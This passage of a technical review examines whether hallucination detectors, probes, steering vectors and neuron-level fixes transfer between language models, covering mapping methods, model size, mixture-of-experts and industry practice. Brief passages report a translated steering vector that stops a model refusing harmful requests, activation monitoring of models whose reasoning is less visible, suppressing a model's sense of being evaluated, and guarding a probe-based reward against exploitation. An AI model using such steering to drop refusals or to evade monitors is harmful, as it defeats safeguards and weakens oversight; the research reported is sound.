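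Reuse works between a base model and its fine-tuned versions, as the base-model tests of H-neuron classifiers showed, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's coordinates. Deng and colleagues also got results no better than chance for two pairs within a family, Llama-3.2-3B to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-8B. But the models in each pair differ in width, and the researchers spaced each vector's entries evenly across a longer vector and filled the gaps with zeros. This would have put most entries in the wrong positions even if the two models' coordinates had matched.

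### Inputs that mean the same in every model

A detector could avoid the problem by using quantities that don't depend on the coordinates. If *R* is a rotation, the distance between two tokens' vectors is the same before and after it:

‖*Rh*₁ − *Rh*₂‖ = ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

Deng and colleagues' method, CHORD, uses relations of this kind. It takes the vectors for three late tokens of the answer at three middle layers and cuts each vector into 64 blocks, which gives 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 pieces. It computes the similarity, distance and relative position of every pair of pieces, and a small attention network turns everything into one score. Each training step holds out one of the source models and favours changes that also help on that model.

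Deng and colleagues trained on two model families and tested on a third, using eight models in all.

| Detector | Average AUROC on an unseen family |
|---|---|
| Four standard trained detectors | 0.498–0.518 |
| Best method that needs no training | 0.715 |
| CHORD without attention to relations | 0.708 |
| CHORD without held-out models in training | 0.727 |
| CHORD | 0.804 |

CHORD scored highest in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. This is good evidence that one trained detector can work on an unfamiliar model family, and that it needs both of its main components to do so. Its smallest advantage was on code, where it scored 0.734 against 0.694. CHORD was tested on new models but not on new benchmarks, so the result doesn't show whether it works when both the model and the kind of question are new. Some of the signal that transfers may come from refusals, which CHORD counts as truthful.

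It is less clear why CHORD works. A rotation preserves distances between whole vectors but not between blocks of them, and CHORD also receives the contents of each block, which depend on the coordinates. It is just as unclear why the simpler features that Deng and colleagues built by hand work. These features use relations between tokens, and they raised transfer from about chance to between 0.62 and 0.67. But by the published formula, they are weighted averages of the original vectors, so they would rotate with those vectors.

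Some measures of attention can also be compared across models. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, built a detector for when models that describe images mention objects that aren't there. It uses measures such as the share of attention that goes to the image, which has the same definition in any model of this type. Before a model mentioned an invented object, its attention was more diffuse, and less of it went to the image in the early layers.

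When the detector suspects a problem, it switches on contrastive decoding, which compares the model's scores for the next word with its scores when the input is distorted:

new score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × distorted score

Suppose α is 1 and the picture shows a plate but no fork. "Fork" scores 5 with the picture and 6 with a blurred copy, while "plate" scores 4.5 and 3. The new scores are 4 for "fork" and 6 for "plate", so the model now names the plate. Hu and colleagues found that applying this correction at every word can spoil correct descriptions, so they apply it only when the detector gives a warning. They found useful attention signals in two models, but the pattern of anomalies varied between them. The method therefore transfers, but a detector trained on one model would probably be less accurate on the other.

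The most portable inputs are the probabilities a model gives to its possible next tokens, which some commercial services reveal. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, trained a detector called GURI on the ten most likely tokens at each step and their probabilities. The tokens help distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. If a model gives 50% to "Canberra" and 45% to "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is", the uncertainty is about the fact, but if the 45% goes to "the" instead, it may be only about the wording. Because companies split text into tokens differently, GURI re-splits every token with one shared tokenizer and gives each piece a fixed random code.

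Goldshtein and colleagues moved detectors between a Gemma, a Llama and a Ministral model without retraining, using three question sets. GURI beat a detector that uses only probabilities in 17 of 18 transfers, by an average of 11 to 14 AUROC points depending on the question set. When they kept the model the same and changed the questions, the average advantage was only 3.8 points. GURI may therefore be partly learning which answers tend to be wrong in a particular question set. On OpenAI's closed model GPT-4.1, GURI's average AUROC was 0.718, against 0.674 for the detector without token identities.

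### One model reads another's answers

A detector can also stay in its own model and judge text that another model wrote. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the training data by checking each item with web searches. In a test set with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

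The probes also reliably detected hallucinations in other models' outputs. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes capture fundamental patterns of hallucination rather than signals specific to one model.

A simpler explanation is that a model that knows the facts can detect the error from the text alone. The probe might flag a false sentence just as well if a person had typed it. The result supports using a shared monitor, but it is not evidence that the model that wrote the answer has matching neurons or any internal signal of the error.

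The results of *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* fit this explanation. The study trained a detector on each model's own TriviaQA answers, then tested it on other models' answers. It compared three sizes of Qwen3 and, in a separate cross-family test, two of those sizes with Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, so some of the signal is specific to the model. But for any given set of answers, the best detector was usually the one for the largest model, Qwen3-32B, even if a different model had generated them. If the main signal were the generating model's hidden uncertainty, that model's own detector should usually do best. A larger model's detector probably does better because the model has learned more of the answers.

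Developers can share labelled text as well as a monitor. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model can be used to train good probes for others, and they released their data. A developer can run its own model over those answers and fit a new probe without repeating the web searches used to label them. This is method transfer with shared training data, so the two models' internal coordinates don't need to match.

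### How to translate activations

For mapped transfer, researchers run both models on the same texts and record a pair of vectors for each text, *a* from the source model and *c* from the target. Because tokenizers differ, some studies use one vector per sentence. Fitting an affine map means choosing its matrix *W* and shift *b* to make the average error as small as possible:

average of ‖*Wa* + *b* − *c*‖

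Here is an example with three texts and two numbers per model:

| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The first text gives the shift, (1, 1). Raising A's first number by 1 changes B by (0, 2), and raising A's second number by 1 changes B by (−1, 0). A vector (*x*, *y*) in A therefore becomes (−*y*, 2*x*) + (1, 1) in B. A new text at (2, 1) in A should be at (−1, 4) + (1, 1) = (0, 5) in B.

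A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations, so the shift cancels out:

(*Wa*₁ + *b*) − (*Wa*₂ + *b*) = *W*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)

The steering vector (2, 1) therefore becomes (−1, 4), not (0, 5).

Probes have to be translated differently from steering vectors. A probe with weights (1, 1) in A computes *x* + *y*. Solving for *x* and *y* in terms of B's numbers gives the equivalent probe in B, with weights (−1, 0.5). But the steering vector (1, 1) becomes (−1, 2). The probe and the steering vector point the same way in A but not in B, because the map stretches one axis and not the other.

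A pure rotation or reflection doesn't cause this problem. To find the best one, researchers subtract each model's average activation and then solve the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which minimizes the sum of ‖*Ra* − *c*‖² over matrices *R* that preserve lengths and angles.

A neural network such as an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then expands it again, can learn curved relationships that a matrix cannot. But if the map from A to B is a curved function *f*, a steering vector *v* translates to *f*(*a* + *v*) − *f*(*a*), which changes with the starting point *a*. One steering vector in A might then need a different translation for every prompt in B.

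### Probes after translation

Alpman and Altun (2026) ran the broadest test of mapped probes in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, covering all 30 ordered pairs of six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. They fitted each rotation on only 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. The table shows results for their simplest probe, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The last column gives the number of labelled examples from the target model needed to train an equally good probe.

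| Task | AUROC when trained in the target | AUROC after translation | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or safe request (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.97 | Up to 4 |
| True or false statement (TruthfulQA) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 21 |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 57 |
| Whether the model gives in to the user | 0.78 | 0.71 | – |

A score of 0.82 on TruthfulQA is impressive for a probe from another company's model, especially as unchanged detectors score about 0.5. But the task is to judge whether a given statement is true, so the right label is the same for every model. Hallucination is closer to the last row, because the label depends on what the target model does.

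On that task, Alpman and Altun attribute 31% of the loss to differences in the models' behaviour and 69% to distortion of the probe's direction. On a narrower set of prompts, differences in behaviour accounted for 98% of the loss. On those prompts, the two models' labels had an agreement score of only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Hallucination detectors would face the same limit if they had learned which questions the source model finds hard. Suppose again that two models each get 40 of the same 100 questions wrong, with 25 errors in common. A perfect detector of the first model's errors would flag 25 of the second model's 40 errors and 15 of its 60 right answers. Its AUROC on the second model would be

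½ × (1 + 25/40 − 15/60) ≈ 0.69

To do better, the translated probe must detect when the second model itself lacks the answer. A test could check for this by using only questions on which the two models differ.

More flexible maps matched the paired sentences better than rotations, even with 20,000 sentences, but they transferred probes less well. Alpman and Altun attribute the poorer transfer to uneven shrinkage, which distorts some directions much more than others. A close match on ordinary text is therefore a poor predictor of whether a probe will transfer.

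The probe that scores highest in the source model does not always score highest after being moved to another model. On TruthfulQA, a probe that accounted for how the activations vary scored 0.93 when trained and tested in the same model, and 0.81 after translation. A simpler probe, the difference between average activations, scored 0.87 and 0.82. A developer who chooses a probe by its score in the source model may therefore pick one that relies on details specific to that model.

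### Steering after translation

The probes in that study only read activations. Alpman and Altun left out interventions because preliminary attempts to write translated vectors or weights back into a running model failed the criteria they had set in advance. A fix has to change the model's activations or weights, so these failures are a reason not to treat their probe results as evidence for a shared fix.

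Translated vectors have changed behaviour in other studies. Bello and colleagues trained their affine maps on ten million tokens of text and moved steering vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They made the larger model write about dogs, and also moved vectors for writing in capitals and in French. Another vector, translated in either direction, stopped the target model refusing harmful requests and had the same effect as one found in that model. On most of a set of multiple-choice tasks, translated vectors shifted the larger model's answers in much the same way as its own vectors did.

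Hallucination is not among the behaviours discussed individually. Both models come from the same family, and each point on the refusal graph averages only 15 samples.

The published formula for translating a steering vector also adds the constant shift, which should cancel out. The shift is the same for every behaviour, so it can't explain why the dog vector produces dogs and the French vector produces French. But it would add an unrelated push to each vector. Steering with the shift alone would measure the size of that effect.

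Bello and colleagues' second kind of evidence is weaker than it looks. They used a linear map to rebuild the small model's 16,384 SAE feature directions from the large model's, and report a total error of about 114. If each direction has length 1, as is usual in SAEs, the full set has a norm of √16,384, or 128, so the map explains 1 − (114/128)², or about 21%, of the squared norm. A least-squares fit to unrelated data would explain about as much (3,584/16,384, or 22%), because each direction in the larger model has 3,584 numbers. The random matrices they used for comparison gave much larger errors, but that could be because their rows were longer.

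According to Bello and colleagues, a 2025 study by Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder and had mixed or negative results with affine maps. Simple maps did better in later work. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) linked models from several families to one well-labelled set of concepts, mainly with rotations, and used the labels to find and steer the same concepts in those models. *PRISM* (2026) applied a similar idea to models that call software tools, fitting a linear map from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family using only harmless inputs.

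*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that translated activations can carry facts between separately trained models. It paired an English model with models trained only on French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese, and fitted rotations between them on sentences with the same meaning. On questions such as which city is a country's capital, inserting translated activations recovered most of the effect of inserting the target model's own activations. For English and German, the same rotations also worked for six other kinds of fact. A simple map can therefore move content into a running model, so the failed attempts by Alpman and Altun don't rule out interventions in general.

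Moving a concept between models is different from moving a fix for hallucination, because the fix must first work in its original model. Roy and colleagues' steering vectors corrected no wrong answers even in their own models, so translating them perfectly to another model would not transfer a fix.

### Why a translated neuron is no longer sparse

Matching neurons one-to-one is a special case of mapping between models. A general map can turn one neuron into a mixture of several. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0), which represents one active neuron, into (0.71, 0.71), which represents two active neurons. In a layer with more than 10,000 neurons, a single H-neuron could become a mixture of thousands.

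A developer could instead translate the neuron's output vector *d* through the residual stream. In the source model, halving the neuron removes *ad*/2, where *a* is the neuron's activation. The equivalent change in the target is to subtract *aWd*/2 at each token. But the target may have no neuron that adds *Wd*, so the change could push the stream away from its normal state instead of removing a fault. The developer would also need to translate the neuron's gate and up vectors to estimate *a* from the target's own activations. The result is context-dependent steering, which would need the same tests as any other steering method.

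### Is a map cheaper than a new search?

Fitting a rotation takes little data or compute. Alpman and Altun needed 600 unlabeled sentences, each passed once through each model. The original H-neuron search needed at least 20,000 answers, not counting those to the questions it discarded. Running a translated probe also takes almost no compute, since it adds only one weighted sum per prompt.

But for someone who only wants a detector, the alternative to translation is training a new probe, not a full H-neuron search. On TruthfulQA, the translated probe performed like a new probe trained on about 21 labelled examples. Alpman and Altun conclude that retraining is usually better if the original labelled texts are still available, and recommend translation when those texts have been deleted or can't be shared. The old labels aren't enough to train a detector for the new model's own hallucinations,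 because the new model gives different answers. However, labelling a few dozen of its answers to trivia questions is easy, and a developer would need more labelled answers than that to check the translated probe and choose a cut-off.

The number of maps also grows quickly with the number of models. Ten models have 90 ordered pairs, but studying each model separately takes only ten searches. Routing every translation through one central model reduces the number of maps but makes the translations somewhat less reliable. When Alpman and Altun chained two rotations on TruthfulQA, the typical chain kept about 96% of the direct translation's advantage over chance, but the worst kept only 63%.

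Finding the vector or the neurons is only part of the work of making a fix, because someone still has to test the fix's effects in the target model, whether the vector or neurons were carried over from another model or found in the target itself.

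## What changes with model size and design

The more a fix's effects vary between models, the more of that testing developers must repeat. Published comparisons don't show hallucination neurons changing predictably as models grow, so developers have no basis in them for extrapolating from a small model to a large one. Many newer models also have designs that make it harder to compile and use a list of these neurons.

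### Small and large models from the same family

Gao and colleagues found that compliance rose more steeply with amplification in their three smaller models (an average slope of 3.03) than in the three larger ones (2.40), and they suggest that larger models are more robust. But the comparison includes only three pairs, with one smaller and one larger model from each family. Even if the larger model had the flatter slope in every pair, chance alone would put all three pairs in the same order a quarter of the time. The gap between the averages could also come from a large difference in one family and none in the others. The "large" Mistral has 24 billion parameters and the "large" Llama has 70 billion, so a difference between those two could come from size or from family.

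Gao and colleagues also scaled a smaller share of neurons in the larger models, on average about 0.07 per thousand, compared with about 0.16 per thousand in the smaller ones. A flatter slope in the larger models might only reflect this difference. Scaling the same share of neurons in every model would test this.

On TriviaQA, H-neurons detected hallucinations more accurately in the larger model of each family, by 6.7 points in Gemma, 12.6 in Llama and 2.6 in Mistral. But random neurons also improved by 12.3 points in Llama, so nearly all of the gain there came from errors being easier to detect with any neurons. On NQ-Open and BioASQ, the larger model did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three.

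The number of selected neurons shows no consistent trend with model size either. It rose in Gemma and Llama but fell by more than 90% in Mistral. Set-up matters about as much as size. Gao et al. and Cavus et al. got counts for the same Gemma-3-4B model that differ by a factor of about four, which is a larger difference than the one between the 8B and 70B Llama models.

### From 3 to 8 billion parameters

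Vaddi and Vaddi measured domain specificity, the drop in AUROC when a detector moves to a new subject, in five models:

| Model | Parameters | AUROC within a domain | Drop across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3B | 0.778 | 0.201 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8B | 0.806 | 0.294 |
| Nemotron | 4B | 0.758 | 0.198 |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.811 | 0.247 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 0.764 | 0.160 |

Vaddi and Vaddi found no steady trend with model size. Phi and Nemotron are almost the same size, yet their drops differ by 0.096, more than twice the difference between the drops of the smallest and largest models. All five models come from different families, so even a clear trend would have been hard to attribute to size. Vaddi and Vaddi note that models of 70 billion parameters or more might behave differently.

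### Is there a signal below 400 million parameters?

In Roy and colleagues' experiments, the best probe for GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.677, slightly higher than the best probes for Pythia-6.9B (0.660) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.671). These results contradict their conclusion that models with fewer than 400 million parameters contain no reliable hallucination signal and that nobody should use activation-based monitoring on them.

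Picking the best layer and token position could have inflated all three scores, but GPT-2 Small also beat Pythia-6.9B at both positions the paper reports separately. It scored 0.619 against 0.603 before the answer began, and 0.633 against 0.604 four tokens later. GPT-2 Small answered about 66 of the 500 questions correctly, so its best score has a margin of error of roughly 0.07. That score is still above chance, but the margin is too wide to rank the three models.

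The claim fits Pythia-160M better, since its best score was 0.583. Roy and colleagues also count Pythia-410M among their "sub-400M" models, and it reached 0.668. Within the Pythia family, whose models share a design and training data, the best score rose with size up to 1.4 billion parameters but fell at 6.9 billion. Detection improved in three of the four steps up in size within a family, counting GPT-2 Small to XL, but there is no threshold at 400 million parameters.

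The small models' signal may be shallow, though. Before the answer began, the probe for GPT-2 Small worked best at a layer 9% of the way through the network, where it probably picks up the wording of the question more than any attempt to recall the answer. The probes also had to separate different sets of questions, because GPT-2 Small got 87% of the questions wrong and Qwen2.5-7B only 36%.

### Neurons inside experts

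In a dense model, such as all the Llama models discussed so far, every neuron takes part at every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead has many separate feed-forward blocks in each layer, called experts, and a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. If the router gives an expert the weight *g*, a neuron in that expert with activation *a* and output vector *d* adds

*g* × *a* × *d* if the router chooses the expert, and 0 otherwise

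Scaling the neuron's activation has no effect when the router chooses other experts. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), a study of steering by switching experts on and off, lists the set-up of four such models. The last column gives the share of tokens that an average expert would handle.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts chosen per layer | Average use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 26B | 4B | 8 of 128 | 1 in 16 |
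| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B | 3B | 8 of 128 | 1 in 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 8 of 256, plus a shared one | 1 in 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | About 5.1B | 4 of 128 | 1 in 32 |

Routing affects the search for H-neurons. If routing is even and independent across tokens, a given routed expert in Gemma-4 handles at least one token of a two-token answer in 1 − (15/16)² ≈ 12% of cases. A neuron in that expert that fired on every wrong answer it processed and on no right ones would still miss 88% of the errors, and its AUROC would be only 0.56. A search that penalizes every extra neuron would probably favour shared experts, which handle every token, or miss much of the signal.

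In a mixture-of-experts model, a fix could also have abrupt side effects. Turning down a neuron changes the residual stream, which routers in later layers use to select experts. If the change makes a router select a different expert, thousands of other neurons are switched on or off.

Studies disagree on whether routing differs during hallucination. *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?* (Fang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that higher layers used different experts for factual and non-factual answers to the same questions. However, the researchers obtained the non-factual answers by adding a system prompt that told the model to mislead. That instruction, which is absent in ordinary hallucination, might explain the different routing. *THESIS-MoE* (2026), a study of sycophancy, cites evidence that routing depends more on topic than on behaviour. If so, neurons found with trivia questions may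 sit in experts that seldom handle law or medicine, and a single list of neurons would cover even fewer subjects than in a dense model.

Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, combined routing measures with ordinary hidden-state and attention scores to build a hallucination detector. Its AUROC for whole answers averaged 0.882 in OLMoE-1B-7B and 0.912 in Gemma-4-26B. The method worked in both models, but the individual signals did not transfer. A measure of how evenly the model had used its experts scored 0.824 in Gemma and 0.599 in OLMoE. The router's uncertainty scored 0.565 in OLMoE and 0.327 in Gemma, where its relationship to hallucination was reversed. Routing measures may add little, since a trained detector without them reached 0.851 in OLMoE and 0.901 in Gemma.

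A fix designed for dense models can make a mixture-of-experts model less accurate. DoLA, which compares early and late layers, improved LLaMA 3-8B's multiple-choice score in tests by Yocam and colleagues. When Fang and colleagues applied it to Qwen-MoE, accuracy fell on all six test sets, including a drop from 71.3% to 45.6% on one about news. They found that Qwen-MoE's predictions barely change between early and late layers, so DoLA has little to compare.

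Their own method compares experts instead. It groups the last layer's experts by what they predict, treats one group as more reliable, and pushes the answer away from the others' predictions. On three factual test sets, it raised accuracy by 13 to 26 points in LLaMA-MoE but by only 3 to 8 in Qwen-MoE. The method works on the predictions of whole experts, so it doesn't show that changing a few neurons inside an expert would be enough. Nobody appears to have published a test of scaling individual H-neurons in a mixture-of-experts model.

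### When reasoning comes before the answer

The original search measures neuron activity on the words of the answer, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. If it invents a date at token 300 and repeats it in its answer at token 4,000, the answer is copying earlier text, and the neurons that were active when the model invented the date may no longer be active.

The closest evidence on neuron selection comes from Vaddi and Vaddi, who asked ordinary models to think step by step. The average AUROC within a domain rose slightly, from 0.783 to 0.806. In 6 of the 30 combinations of model and domain, the model gave identical answers with and without the instruction. Detection improved in 18 of the other 24 and got worse in 6. On trivia, AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.995 in Mistral and fell from 0.805 to 0.698 in Llama. The 0.995 is suspiciously high. The detector may be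 picking up on unfinished responses, which their string matching would mark as wrong.

On trivia, the instruction to reason step by step also cut the number of selected neurons from 131 to 55 in Nemotron and more than doubled it in Phi. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that step-by-step reasoning moves the signal to different neurons, but they don't report how many neurons were selected both with and without the instruction. If all 55 of Nemotron's neurons were among the original 131, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets would be 0.42. Repeating a search with a new random seed gave an average similarity of 0.467, so even these large changes in number could partly reflect variation between seeds.

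Models trained to reason may differ more. *PhantomBench* (2026), a hallucination benchmark, found that reasoning models hallucinated more often than others, in line with studies reviewed in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, because GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. Reasoning training could therefore matter more than output length, and an H-neuron list would need retesting after that training.

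*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats hallucination as a state that develops during reasoning, and tracks it step by step. It notes that the best layers to read may vary between architectures, and leaves correction to future work. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) instead reads the model before it writes anything, selecting neurons at the last token of the prompt in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on those neurons performed about as well as probes on the residual stream with the same number of inputs. Reading the model this early avoids having to find the answer in a long text, but it can't detect a mistake the model makes halfway through its reasoning.

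Long reasoning also gives a fix more chances to do damage. If turning down some neurons changed one token in a thousand, a three-token answer would almost always stay the same, but a 3,000-token chain of reasoning would have about a 95% chance of at least one change, which could alter everything after it.

### Images and diffusion

Models that describe images can invent objects. *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (2026) removed some of these by suppressing single units in LLaVA-1.5, such as one for "dog" when the picture showed a partly hidden sheep. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are SAE features of the image encoder. They stand for particular objects, so a fixed list would not work, because permanently suppressing "dog" would make the model miss real dogs. The wrong unit has to be identified for each picture.

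Diffusion language models usually contain transformers, but they fill in an answer over many passes instead of writing it from left to right. A neuron therefore has a different score for the same word at every pass, and the original search has no rule for choosing a pass. *TDGNet* (2026) argues that existing detectors are poorly suited to these models because a single pass doesn't give a reliable confidence score, and that a detector should follow the whole process. *TRE* (2026) provides a detector that needs no training. Of the two best-known diffusion models, LLaDA mostly fills in words from left to right in practice, while Dream is more flexible (*Lost in Diffusion*, 2026). A search for H-neurons might therefore be easier to adapt to LLaDA.

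Roy and colleagues say their results don't cover some designs, including state-space models, which replace attention with a running memory. No one seems to have published a search for hallucination neurons in these models. Some of them, such as Mamba, have no separate feed-forward block, so researchers would first have to decide what counts as a neuron.

### The largest model tested

The largest model with a published neuron-level intervention aimed at hallucination appears to be Llama-3.3-70B. Gao and colleagues scaled about 23 of its neurons, but they measured compliance rather than wrong answers to ordinary questions. The largest model in which an intervention was tested for factual accuracy is Qwen2.5-32B, which Chen and colleagues used in their work on citations. For accuracy on ordinary questions, the largest is Llama-3.1-8B.

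Most of the other evidence comes from models about that size. Vankadaru and colleagues steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of medical questions, using either the neurons with the highest CETT scores or one of two directions that separated right answers from wrong ones. None of these methods gave reliable control across the 16 combinations of model and question set, and steering the selected neurons was not meaningfully better than steering random ones.

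*Routes of Reasoning* steers whole experts in GPT-OSS-120B, but to change how the model reasons, not to reduce hallucination. GPT-OSS-120B has more parameters in total than Llama-3.3-70B, but it uses only about 5.1 billion per token, while Llama-3.3-70B uses all 70 billion. Which model ranks as larger therefore depends on whether one counts total parameters or those used per token.

Llama-3.3-70B came out in December 2024 and is far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those models are closed, so outside researchers can't scale their neurons' activations. Size alone doesn't prevent larger tests, since Cammarata has already examined neurons in models with trillions of parameters. The Llama experiment covered only one dense model and didn't count wrong answers, so it gives little basis for predicting what the same fix would do in today's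 best models.

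## What adoption across the industry would require

Only the companies that build closed models can edit those models' neurons, and they wouldn't adopt a neuron-level fix unless it did something their existing methods don't.

### What companies measure and monitor

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on pre-release tests, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has separate tests for factual hallucinations, false premises and missing context. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 classifies answers from memory as correct, incorrect or abstained. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. Mythos 5.1 would therefore have looked better than Mythos 5 on accuracy alone but worse on the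 number of wrong answers alone.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on a hard set of questions in 12 languages. The model answered 12.1% incorrectly and expressed uncertainty on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct.

Companies also read their models' activations, mainly to catch misuse and misbehaviour. The Opus 4.8 card describes large-scale monitoring of activations and an experiment in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic considers such monitoring increasingly urgent because its newest model is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The model's text may therefore reveal less about what it is doing.

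*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn at Google DeepMind from reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár and colleagues, 2026) covers probes that detect misuse. Some developers also support outside research. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, lists SAE collections from Google DeepMind for Gemma and from Alibaba for Qwen.

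None of this is a permanent edit to neurons to reduce hallucination. But a company could make such an edit without announcing it, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nobody has.

### Internal features as training rewards

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has gone further than monitoring. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucination in Gemma-3-12B through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts. Each attempt needs a score, but checking every claim in a long answer by web search is too slow and expensive at the scale of training. They instead ran the searches once, trained probes to predict the results, and used the probes to score attempts.

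The work started with about 20,000 prompts that ask for long factual answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated. One probe identifies the words that make up a claim (AUROC 0.88), and another classifies the claim as supported or hallucinated (AUROC 0.94).

When the second probe raises an alarm, the system asks Gemma in a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. In one example, Gemma had written that the actress Grace Kelly staged plays at a family estate called "Kylemore Manor". Its correction said that no such estate existed and named the academy where Kelly had trained. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score these replies. The training reward is

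reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma scores replies for legibility and relevance. The three scores are multiplied, so a reply that exploits the probe but makes no sense scores close to zero overall.

The reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new reply, so the model in training can raise its score only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own activations.

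After 360 training steps, the full system hallucinated 58% less than the original model. At each alarm it generated 32 possible replies and used the probes to choose one. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors in the first place | 10% |
| Corrections left in the text prevent later errors | 35% |
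| Corrections and retractions deal with individual errors | 13% |
| Hallucinations remaining | 42% |

Only the first 10% would remain if the trained model ran without the probes. The original Gemma, with the probes and inserted corrections but no extra training, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, about half of the total reduction. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges that part of the benefit comes from inserting corrections into the text, regardless of their quality.

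In use, 85% of the system's alarms were justified, but it caught only 56% of hallucinations. It corrected 22% of those it caught and properly retracted another 36%. So out of every 100 hallucinations, it corrected about 12 and properly retracted about 20.

The trained model achieved this while making nearly as many checkable claims as the original. It made 63.4 per answer without inserted corrections and 59.1 with them, compared with 63.6 for the original. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the original, but MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Goodfire describes this as "no degradation on standard benchmarks", which is too generous, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions and a two-point drop is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Prasad and colleagues also report that repeated corrections occasionally made the text degenerate. Gemini graded both the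 training data and the final results, so any errors it tends to miss could have affected both, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini and web search, compared with about $3,800 with the probes. The shorter account gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole training run. These figures cover the scoring but not the web searches used to produce the probes' training data.

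The study's probes read whole activation vectors, and its training can change weights throughout the network, so the method is not a sparse neuron-level fix. The study used only one model, so it provides no evidence of transfer between families. It does bear on transfer within a lineage, because reward probes trained on the original Gemma worked equally well on the activations of the trained version. A detector can therefore keep working after a round of training aimed at the behaviour it detects.

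### Access, labels and long answers

To search for H-neurons, a developer needs the model's weights and activations. Companies have both for their own models, and anyone can get them for an open-weight model. Storage is a minor problem because the search keeps only averages. For Llama-3.3-70B, the 4,000 lists of scores in a standard search would take about 37 gigabytes at four bytes per score. The largest models need more engineering, but Goodfire published a post in February 2026 on collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

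Labelled errors are harder to get. A standard search needs at least 20,000 answers. Detectors transfer poorly between subjects, so a developer who wanted to cover six subjects might need 120,000 answers for every model. For trivia, a program can label the answers by comparing each one with a reference.

Long answers need a different approach, such as the web-search labelling that Obeso and colleagues used. A person who checked 50 of their labels agreed with 84%, which is consistent with a true rate of about 71% to 92%. Obeso and colleagues also found that probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, and outperformed probes trained on short answers when tested on long ones. H-neuron searches have mostly used short answers, so a company whose customers want legal analyses or medical advice should not assume that neurons found with trivia questions will detect errors in them.

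### Folding the fix into the weights

Once a developer has a list of neurons, a fixed edit is easy to deploy. Cavus and colleagues describe their intervention in one place as multiplying activations and in another as multiplying weights of the down projection. The two are equivalent. Let *a* be the activations in a layer, *D* the down projection, and *S* a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's scaling factor, which is 1 for every neuron left alone. Then

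*D*(*Sa*) = (*DS*)*a*

The left side scales the activations while the model runs. On the right, *DS* is the down projection with each neuron's column already multiplied by its factor. For a single neuron, (α*a*) × *d* = *a* × (α*d*). A developer can therefore replace *D* with *DS* once, without scaling the activations at runtime. The edited model uses the same amount of memory and runs at the same speed as the original.

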